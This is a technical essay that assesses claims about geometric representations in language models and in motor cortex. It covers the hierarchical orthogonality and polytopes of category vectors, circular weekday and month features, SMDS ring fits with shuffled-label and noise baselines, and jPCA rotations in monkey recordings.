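The proof starts with a vocabulary no larger than d. Whitening then makes all the token vectors perpendicular to one another, apart from a small correction for centring that doesn't affect the result. Golechha and colleagues illustrate this with six tokens, a to f. They declare a, b and c to be "bleggs" and make a the only "lant", which is a kind of blegg. If each token vector has length one and each category vector is the average of its tokens, then ℓ_blegg = (a + b + c)/3 and

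ℓ_blegg · (ℓ_lant − ℓ_blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0.

An invented hierarchy thus passes the test exactly. (One version of the example adds the tokens instead of averaging them. That gives 1 − 3 = −2, so the averaging is essential.)

For models such as Gemma, which have far more tokens than dimensions, the proof treats token vectors as independent random draws from a sphere. The cosine between two such vectors is typically about 1/√d, or 0.022 for Gemma, so the relation should hold approximately.

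Trained vectors are not independent draws, but whitening still guarantees part of the conclusion. It fixes the root-mean-square inner product over all pairs of tokens at √d, about 45, while the average squared length is 2,048. Noise has the same values, so finding that most pairs of Gemma's tokens are nearly perpendicular would not be a discovery. But the guarantee covers only the average over 33 billion pairs. A category of 100 words has 4,950 pairs, which could all be closely aligned without noticeably changing that average.

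High dimension alone also does not make a parent vector p perpendicular to c − p, the difference between a child vector c and its parent. If p and c are unrelated, they are nearly perpendicular to each other, so p·(c − p) is about −‖p‖². If they also have equal length, the cosine between p and c − p is about −0.71, far from the zero of a right angle. In the blegg example, the cosine is zero because token a appears in both lists. The right angle in this part of the proof therefore comes mostly from nested lists and averaging.

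The polytope argument needs much weaker assumptions. Park and colleagues define the polytope as the convex hull of the category vectors, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all, and any set of categories has one. Three vectors form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and five form a four-dimensional simplex unless they fit into fewer dimensions. Golechha and colleagues add that, in high dimensions, another random vector almost never falls inside the shape formed by the others.

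### The reply and the split-word test

Kiho Park, the paper's first author, replied in the comments on the first post. Park pointed out that the plot of joy and sadness used the plane spanned by sadness and all emotions, so nobody had estimated a vector for joy. With the critics' word lists, the cosine between joy and sadness was 0.2246, about ten times the typical value for unrelated vectors. The cosine between sadness and the difference of the two was 0.6818, so that pair was not perpendicular. The post's reading of that plot was therefore wrong, but the simplex is still in doubt because nonsense words reproduced it.

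Park also agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines, and the revised paper added two. One replaces the parent with a random category, and the cosines move far from zero. By the calculation for unrelated vectors, this should happen whenever the two categories have little in common. The baseline shows that parents and children are related, but they could be related only through the words they share.

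The more informative baseline shuffles the vectors among the tokens. After the shuffle, a child list might effectively contain dog, sandwich and running, and its parent list the same three words plus France, scientist and diamond. The cosines stayed near zero. The paper's appendix explains why with the same arithmetic as in the blegg example, and the two sides agree on this point.

Park and colleagues then estimated each category's vector from an independently drawn 70% of its words. The right angles remained among the real vectors but not the shuffled ones. The paper describes this sampling as breaking the set inclusion, but the lists still overlap heavily, because about 70% of the words drawn for a child category are also drawn for its parent.

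For plain averages of random vectors, the effect of this sampling is easy to calculate. If the parent's full list is R times as long as the child's, the expected cosine is

−0.3/√(R − 0.4).

The table gives the values for a parent list twice as long as the child's.

| Words used for parent and child | Cosine expected from random vectors | Cosine Park and colleagues found in Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Full lists, child inside parent | 0 | Close to 0 |
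| 70% of each list, drawn independently | −0.24 | Close to 0 |
| Lists of the same sizes with no shared words | −0.58 | Not tested |

Park and colleagues rightly call a cosine of −0.2 "highly nontrivial" in so many dimensions, but it comes from the missing 30% of shared words and needs no semantic explanation. A split with no shared words would have separated the real vectors from the shuffled ones much more clearly.

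### What did the real vectors show?

Gemma's vectors pass the split test partly because words in a real category share a direction. In a separate experiment, Park and colleagues fitted each category on 70% of its words and projected the rest. The held-out words landed close to 1 and random words close to 0. With shuffled vectors, the held-out words also landed near 0. This is the best evidence in the paper that the categories exist in Gemma, and the critics' plots don't test it because they show fitted words. A shared direction also makes losing some shared words matter less. If held-out words land at 0.9, then in the parent's average the shared direction has nine times the squared length of the chance part, and the shift of −0.24 shrinks to a third or less.

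The right angle means less than the word "hierarchy" suggests. It requires mammals to sit, on average, at the same point along the animal axis as animals in general, so that no kind of animal is more "animal" than another. Part of this is true of any data. If the subcategories together cover the parent's list, the parent's average is the weighted average of theirs, so the weighted steps from parent to child cancel out. The inner products of those steps with the animal axis must then have a weighted mean of zero, and only their spread around zero is informative.

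The estimator also pushes the cosines toward zero. Multiplying by C⁻¹ favours axes on which all the listed animals have nearly the same value, and such axes always exist when there are fewer words than dimensions, as in data piling. Any sublist of those animals then has nearly the same average as the full list. Park and colleagues did not use plain averages, so neither argument determines their cosines exactly, but both make values near zero weaker evidence than they appear. Without whitening, the cosines were not close to zero, so the finding also depends on accepting the whitened space as the right one.

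The paper's intervention test has a similar weakness. Adding the normalised direction from plant to animal changed the difference between the model's scores for animal and plant words by 5.1 on average, while the difference between reptile and mammal words changed by only −0.06, with a standard deviation of 1.2. This is weak evidence of precise control, because the change equals the inner product of the added direction with the difference between two token vectors, whatever the context, and the words tested were those used to fit the direction. Two random lists of 100 words would give a change of about 6.4, and two sublists of one parent list would give about zero, with a standard deviation of 1.4.

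Similarity between siblings is harder to explain away. The vectors for mammal and bird had a substantial cosine in Gemma, and across the WordNet tree the cosines followed the distances between categories. Shuffling made the sibling vectors nearly perpendicular. Overlap can't account for the similarity because siblings mostly have separate word lists, and high dimension can't because it would make the vectors perpendicular.

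Park replied that the contribution is defining vectors "with a notion of magnitude", from which the polytope follows. This makes the claim about where words land rather than about the shape. The theory puts all of a category's words at its corner, though Park acknowledged that real words are slightly dispersed. Plotting held-out words in the same three-dimensional pictures could test this. Held-out words from a nonsense category should fall near the centre, about 4.5 units from their corner for a list of 100, while the projection results suggest that held-out mammals would land near theirs. That result would support separate categories, but not any particular arrangement of them.

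The exchange didn't resolve the disagreement. When Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) presented the paper at ICLR in April 2025, polytopes were still one of its three main results. The critics' blog post came out the same week with its conclusion unchanged.

### Later tests of the hierarchy

In a more recent experiment, *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) look for the hierarchy without fitting category vectors. They note that words closer together in WordNet appear together more often in text. They prove that, if this frequency depends only on distance in the tree, the principal components of simple word embeddings must separate the broad branches of the tree first and then the finer ones. For a small tree of organisms, the second component separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers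 from trees.

To test this, they sampled trees of 15 words from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each starting word, and measured how well the leading components matched the prediction. Both word2vec-style embeddings and Gemma's unembedding vectors matched it much better than they did after the words were shuffled. Each point is a single word's own vector and PCA sets the axes, so labels choose the words but not where they land. (In the published picture, Nava and Wyart did choose one direction to show from a pair of components that the theory leaves tied.)

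They also repeated the parent–child test, again with 70% samples. Their model built only from co-occurrence gave cosines near zero, much like Gemma's. They conclude that the pattern need not reflect a mechanism specific to hierarchy, since ordinary word statistics can produce it. That conclusion seems right, but their baseline replaces the parent with an unrelated one, which also removes the shared words. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of word statistics from the effect of overlapping lists.

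*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) tries to recover the relations themselves. It predicts that one concept is a kind of another when the first projects strongly onto the second's attributes. Its best F1 score, which penalises both missed and false relations, was 77.1 out of 100, for animals in a Llama model. The method beat both random directions and plain category averages in every domain tested.

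All the tests on Gemma's unembedding vectors are limited to concepts that fit in a single token. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes that this excludes relations such as Babe Ruth being a baseball player. It instead fits a linear map from a child concept's representation in an earlier layer to its parent's in a later one. It treats recovering a parent this way as a separate question from what shape the representations have.

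## Which reported rings survive the checks?

The circles of weekdays and months in language models have strong support, because researchers found them without using labels and could change a model's answers by moving its activations around the circle. The ring of dates that Tiblias and colleagues fitted with SMDS clearly beats shuffled labels, but they did not test its calendar order. Their ring of clock times does little better than noise. Recordings from the motor cortex of monkeys contain rotations, but researchers disagree about whether these are more than neurons firing in a fixed sequence.

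### Finding circles without labels

Engels and colleagues began with sparse autoencoders, which learn their dictionary of directions without labels. Two directions are enough to describe every point on a circle, but then nearly every point needs both. The training penalty on active directions therefore favours many directions spread around the circle, with only a few in use at a time. Neighbours on the circle point in almost the same direction, which makes them easy to group:

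1. Sort the dictionary's directions into groups with high cosine similarity.
2. Rebuild each activation from the directions in one group, and drop any activation that uses none of them.
3. Run PCA on the rebuilt activations and look for shapes.

*Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes how much searching this took. For GPT-2, the researchers sorted about 25,000 directions into 1,000 groups and looked at roughly 500 of the groups on the first four principal components. For Mistral 7B, a larger model, they inspected about 2,000 of 2,700 groups. Weekdays and months formed circles in calendar order in both models.

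The labels affected the result only when someone looked at the coloured plots and picked the clearest. Four components give six pairs of axes, so 500 groups give 3,000 possible plots. If every plot showed the twelve months in random order, the chance of finding the calendar order even once would be about 1 in 6,700. Weekdays have only 360 circular orders, so 3,000 such plots would contain about eight correct ones by chance. In practice, few groups of directions are likely to respond to all seven weekdays, which makes a chance match less likely, but the months are still the stronger evidence.

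The hole in the middle of the circle is less convincing than the order. Step 2 drops activations that use none of the group's directions, and this could remove points from the centre of a filled disc.

Engels and colleagues also scored the groups automatically, using two indices. The first is high when no rotation of the axes makes the two coordinates independent. The second is high when many points fit into a narrow band, as they would if the group mixed separate one-dimensional features. A circle should score high on the first and low on the second. When they ranked 1,000 groups by a combination of the indices, the groups for weekdays, months and years were all in the top 28. These scores don't use the names of days or months, so they rely less on a viewer's judgment, but they don't test whether the points follow calendar order.

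In Mistral's plots, the word "winter" activates a region between December and January, and "weekend" falls between Saturday and Sunday. Both words land where a calendar would put them, although neither is one of the twelve months or seven days. This further evidence resembles the withheld-class test, but Engels and colleagues did not predict these positions in advance.

### Does moving a point around the circle change the answer?

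To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 got 10 of the month questions right, fewer than the 12 expected from random guessing.

They then changed the activation at the starting day. For each layer, they fitted a circular probe on five principal components. They moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. If the model uses the circle, changing "Monday" to "Thursday" in this way should turn the answer from Wednesday into Saturday.

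In the early layers, this had almost the same effect as replacing the whole layer's activations with those from a prompt with the other starting day. It usually worked better than replacing all five principal components. The effect faded after layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the starting day to the end of the prompt.

They also tried positions that no real prompt produces, on a grid of 21 distances from the centre and 100 angles. They concluded from the resulting answers that Mistral encodes the starting day in the angle.

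These experiments show that the plane carries the day that the model uses, but they don't establish the order of the days. Suppose the seven days were equidistant and a researcher fitted a probe with the days in an invented order. If θₖ is the angle assigned to day k and μₖ is the average activation for that day, measured from the overall average, the intervention for day j adds a multiple of

Σₖ cos(θₖ − θⱼ) μₖ.

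This vector is more similar to μⱼ than to any other day's average, so a model that identifies the day by similarity would classify it as day j, and the intervention would work for all 360 orders. Five components would make this slightly less exact, because seven equidistant days need six. Repeating the intervention with scrambled orders would distinguish the two explanations, because the scrambled versions should mostly fail if the ring is flat.

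Another of their experiments comes close to this test. They projected Mistral's activations onto the plane they had found with the autoencoder, then fitted the circular probe within that plane. A linear map within a plane can't rearrange the days around the centre, so the calendar order comes from the plane itself, which was found without labels.

The effect was measured by comparing the model's scores for the original and the new answer, with lower numbers meaning a more successful intervention. At layer 8, the probe on the autoencoder's plane reached −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the probe on five components. When both layer-8 probes were applied to layer 6, the plane probe still reached −2.32, while the five-component probe had almost no effect (0.03). The five-component probe, which had more freedom, had apparently fitted details of layer 8 that did not carry over to layer 6.

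The earlier version of the paper also looked for a circle of answer days. Near the end of the prompt, the leading principal components showed none. Engels and colleagues then subtracted everything they could predict from the starting day alone or the duration alone, and PCA on the remainder showed a clear circle of answers. The subtraction uses labels but isn't fitted to a ring. Each starting day occurs once with every possible answer, so the subtraction leaves intact any pattern that depends only on the answer.

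The main text of the published paper reports no shuffled-label control for the circular probe, but later work provides other checks. Gupta and colleagues found weekday clusters in held-out web text, and Karkada and colleagues obtained the circle of months with PCA, without choosing among groups of dictionary directions. Together with the interventions, these results make it very unlikely that label leakage produced the circles.

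### How does SMDS score a ring?

Tiblias and colleagues used labels from the start. Their prompts describe three people and end with a cue such as "The first person that took a bus was". They labeled each activation with the correct person's date or time. They kept only prompts that the model answered correctly, up to a limit of 500 activations.

SMDS then works in four steps:

1. Calculate the ideal distance dᵢⱼ between every pair of labels, and put the squared distances in a table D.
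2. Subtract the row and column averages from D, add back the overall average, and multiply by −½. The result, B, contains the inner products between the ideal points.
3. Multiply the three leading eigenvectors of B by the square roots of their eigenvalues. This gives the ideal coordinates Y.
4. Fit the map W = (XᵀX + 0.1 I)⁻¹XᵀY, where X contains the centred activations and I is the identity matrix.

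A ring needs only two dimensions, so its third coordinate is zero and the third plotted axis stays empty. The map places a held-out activation at a position pᵢ, and the stress is

S = Σ(‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σdᵢⱼ²,

summed over all pairs of held-out points. Tiblias and colleagues report −log S, using the natural logarithm, so higher scores are better.

The study tested seven shapes on every layer. Its main scores come from ten-fold cross-validation repeated five times, and it also used 500 bootstrap resamplings. The shuffled-label control used five-fold cross-validation, with about 400 points fitted and 100 held out in each fold. All these fits have fewer points than dimensions, so only the held-out scores are informative.

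The table gives scores for five circular fits, all to instruction-tuned models. The first column of numbers is the shuffled score plus the reported gap.

| Labels | Model | Real labels | Shuffled labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Llama-3.2-3B | 1.927 | 0.995 | 0.932 |
| Dates | Qwen2.5-3B | 2.930 | 0.855 | 2.075 |
| Dates | Gemma 2 2B | 2.369 | 0.806 | 1.563 |
| Clock times | Llama-3.2-3B | 1.210 | 0.987 | 0.223 |
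| Clock times | Qwen2.5-3B | 1.044 | 0.978 | 0.066 |

Tiblias and colleagues conclude from the full set of controls that SMDS doesn't force a structure onto data that lack one. The gap between real and shuffled labels is large for dates in all three models, but for clock times it is small enough that the details of the control matter. The researchers tested the shuffled labels only on the shape that had scored best with the real labels, instead of searching all seven shapes again, which gives the real labels a small advantage.

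### How well can noise score?

A score near 1 may look like partial success, but points that have nothing to do with their labels can reach it. Suppose the held-out points form a round Gaussian cloud with standard deviation s on each axis. The distance between two of them has an average of s√π and a mean square of 4s². If the labels are spread evenly around a ring of radius one, the ideal distances have an average of 4/π and a mean square of 2. Because the two sets of distances are unrelated, the expected stress is

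S = (4s² − 2 × s√π × 4/π + 2)/2 = 1 − (4/√π)s + 2s².

This is lowest when s = 1/√π, or 0.56. The stress is then

S = 1 − 2/π = 0.363,

which is a score of 1.01. Most of the shuffled scores in the table are close to this value.

Shuffled scores also depend on the size of the cloud under this formula. If all the points sit at the centre, the stress is 1 and the score is 0. If the cloud is much too wide, the score is negative. The difference between 0.806 for Gemma and 0.995 for Llama may therefore come only from how widely their held-out points scatter. Researchers could remove this effect by rescaling each projection to its best size before calculating the stress.

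Clouds of other shapes can score slightly higher than a Gaussian. The best one looks like points spread evenly over a sphere and then flattened onto a disc. Its stress is exactly 1/3, which gives a score of 1.10, and no flat cloud unrelated to the labels can score higher in a large sample. Qwen's 1.044 for clock times is below that limit, so noise could explain it, while Llama's 1.210 is above it.

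The scores can be converted to shares of variance explained by assuming that each held-out point lands on a smaller copy of the target ring, at the size that gives the best score, plus Gaussian scatter. Under that assumption, the date would account for about 69% of the variance in held-out positions in Llama, 81% in Gemma and 89% in Qwen. The clock time would account for about 26% in Llama and 5% in Qwen.

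Noise also affects the comparison between shapes. The same calculation gives a Gaussian cloud a best score of 1.01 on a circle, 0.83 on a semicircle and 0.55 on a line. For clock times in Qwen, the average scores over 500 resamplings were 1.13, 0.81 and 0.56. The circle scored highest of the seven shapes, but noise alone would have put these three shapes in the same order with similar scores, so the circle's rank is almost no evidence that Qwen arranges clock times in a ring.

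Tiblias and colleagues also report that SMDS could not recover a well-organised shape for clock times at the last token of the prompt, although it found a clear circle at the token of the time itself. These prompts contain two times in the same format: when someone did something and what time it is now. Tiblias and colleagues suggest that the representations of the two times may interfere with each other, or that the last token doesn't store the relevant time.

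### Is the ring of dates in calendar order?

Doing better than shuffled labels doesn't show that the dates lie in calendar order, just as it didn't for the twelve equidistant months. Tiblias and colleagues don't report a scrambled-order baseline or a test with withheld months.

Their labels are days of the year, but a map could score very well using only the month. If it placed every date at the middle of its month's arc, the points would miss their targets by at most 15 degrees. The stress would be about 0.011, for a score of 4.5, far above the 1.9 to 2.9 that the models reached. The models could therefore have reached their scores by representing twelve unordered months with some scatter, with the map inventing the order.

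The comparison between shapes doesn't rule this out, because twelve unordered months were not among the seven candidates. One candidate was a set of equidistant clusters, which scored only 0.46 for dates in Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 2.27 for the circle. But that candidate treats every date as its own cluster, and three dimensions can hold only four equidistant clusters. The semicircle, which keeps December far from January, scored 2.15, and noise already favours the circle over the semicircle. The circle's small lead is therefore weak evidence that the year closes into a loop.

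A researcher could run both missing tests on the same data, keeping the days within each scrambled month in order. The circles of month names found without labels make a positive result plausible, but they come from different prompts and token positions.

Tiblias and colleagues also tested whether models use the structures. They added random noise to the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B at the last token of the date or time, only in the few dimensions that SMDS had found. Accuracy fell as the noise grew, even when they disturbed only two dimensions. Noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect.

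This supports the claim that the SMDS dimensions carry information the model needs. It isn't evidence for a ring, because noise that makes March look like August would harm the answers however the months were arranged. The noise was also drawn in the coordinates of the plot and mapped back to the full space with the inverse of W. If W has small coefficients, its inverse makes the noise larger, so a fair comparison needs noise of equal length in the random subspaces. Noise in the dimensions of a scrambled ring would be a better control for the shape.

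The last piece of evidence is a correlation between the quality of the shapes and the accuracy of the answers. It was 0.51 across tasks in three Llama models that performed better than chance, but −0.03 in the three models of the main analysis, which came from different families. Even the positive result is hard to interpret, because tasks with four categories, such as seasons, get much higher scores than tasks with hundreds of dates, whether or not the model uses the shape.

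### Rotations in the motor cortex

Neuroscientists have argued longer about a different kind of ring. In 2012, Churchland and colleagues reported that activity in a monkey's motor cortex rotates while the animal reaches for a target. They argued that treating the neurons as a dynamical system, in which the population's current state drives the next one, explains this activity better than assuming that each neuron represents some feature of the movement.

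The evidence came from a method called jPCA. It uses the order of the measurements in time instead of class labels:

1. Subtract each neuron's average response over all types of reach, so that only differences between reaches remain.
2. Reduce the population's activity to six principal components, X.
3. Calculate how fast each component changes, and find the matrix M that best predicts this change from the current state, Ẋ = MX.
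4. Plot the plane in which M produces the strongest rotation.

jPCA requires its matrix M to be skew-symmetric, so each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. The predicted change MX is then always at right angles to the state X, so the state stays at a constant distance from the centre as it moves. A six-by-six matrix of this kind has 15 free coefficients, which gives jPCA much less freedom than a regression onto a ring, but jPCA can describe the data only as rotations.

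Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation*, argued that a simple firing sequence is enough to explain the result. If one neuron's activity follows a sine wave and another's follows a cosine wave, plotting one against the other gives a circle. More generally, a population's state rotates whenever its neurons peak one after another.

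They looked for such a sequence in Churchland's recordings of 218 neurons during 108 types of reach. When they sorted the neurons by the time of their average peak, a wave of activity ran from the first neuron to the last, and roughly the same order appeared in the individual types of reach. The principal components still followed curved paths after they shuffled the types of reach separately for each neuron, because this shuffle does not change when a neuron usually fires.

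jPCA with its standard settings found only noise in the shuffled data. Lebedev and colleagues attribute this to step 1, since the shuffle had made the responses to different reaches very similar and the subtraction removed most of what they shared. The circles returned when they skipped the subtraction. They also returned when they delayed the activity by 100 milliseconds in half of the reaches. Subtracting the average of an early and a late wave leaves part of the difference between them, and this difference also passes from neuron to neuron.

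Simulated neurons gave the same results. Each neuron's response was a single bump of random height that peaked slightly later than the previous neuron's. The simulation included nothing specific to movement, but jPCA produced circles from it once groups of reaches started at different times. It produced none when all the neurons peaked together. A sequence with varying start times is therefore enough for jPCA to produce rotations, although not all data will produce them.

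The last experiment used ordinary regression to map the neurons to a chosen curve, with time as the label. The recordings produced both a circle and a figure eight, even when the map was fitted on half of the types of reach and tested on the other half. Time points play the same role here as the equidistant months. The jPCA analysis used 61 time points, fewer than the number of neurons, so a linear map can send the average activity at each time point almost anywhere. Because different reaches have similar time courses, the held-out ones follow the same chosen curve.

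The figure eight shows that a held-out test can't validate a curve the researcher chose in advance. This is a weaker objection to jPCA, because researchers can't set it to produce a figure eight.

### Do the rotations survive matched random data?

The other criticism concerns which random data the rotations should be compared with. In *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016) simulated neurons that followed only the speed and direction of the hand, each with its own delay. The simulation produced rotations even though the neurons did not drive one another.

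Michaels and colleagues designed a stricter shuffle, which reassigns each neuron's responses to different reaches while preserving the overall relationships between neurons. The rotations in the recordings depended on how responses were matched to reaches, while those in the simulation did not. They took this difference as support for a dynamical system.

In 2017, Elsayed and Cunningham proposed a more general test of whether a pattern in a population is expected from simpler features of the data. As Li explains in *In search of real dynamical behavior of neural circuits*, these features are the tuning of single neurons, the correlation of firing rates over time, and the correlation between neurons. The test repeats the analysis on random data that share these features with the recordings. It extends the covariance-matched null from one table of correlations to three.

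According to *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* (2024), the test confirmed that the dynamical structure in motor cortex was not a by-product of the simpler features. This is good evidence that smooth, correlated activity is not enough for jPCA to produce rotations this strong.

However, the test doesn't answer the objection of Lebedev and colleagues. A firing sequence depends on which neuron peaks when, which correlations over time and correlations between neurons, taken separately, don't determine. Random data can match both and still lack the sequence, so recordings that contain only a sequence could pass the test. The two results are compatible, since a travelling wave of activity could explain the rotations even though they are more than a by-product of simple correlations.

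Recordings from other movements help to show that the method doesn't force rotations to appear. Suresh, Goodman and colleagues (2020), in *Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp*, used several methods to analyze activity while monkeys grasped objects, and did not find the rotational dynamics seen in the same brain area during reaching. An analysis that produced rotations from any motor activity should have found them in both movements.

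Evidence from outside the fit is even more persuasive. In *Spontaneous brain-wide rotational dynamics constrain cue-evoked behavior*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) identified a rotation in the brain activity of mice at rest. Its phase when a randomly timed cue arrived predicted whether the mouse would pull a lever. Neither the cue nor the response was used to identify the rotation, so leakage from either can't explain the prediction. This test matters because their method searches for rotations even in directions of low variance and could easily find them in noise, so a clean plot alone would prove little. The result concerns activity across the mouse cortex, though, and doesn't show what the rotations in a reaching monkey mean.
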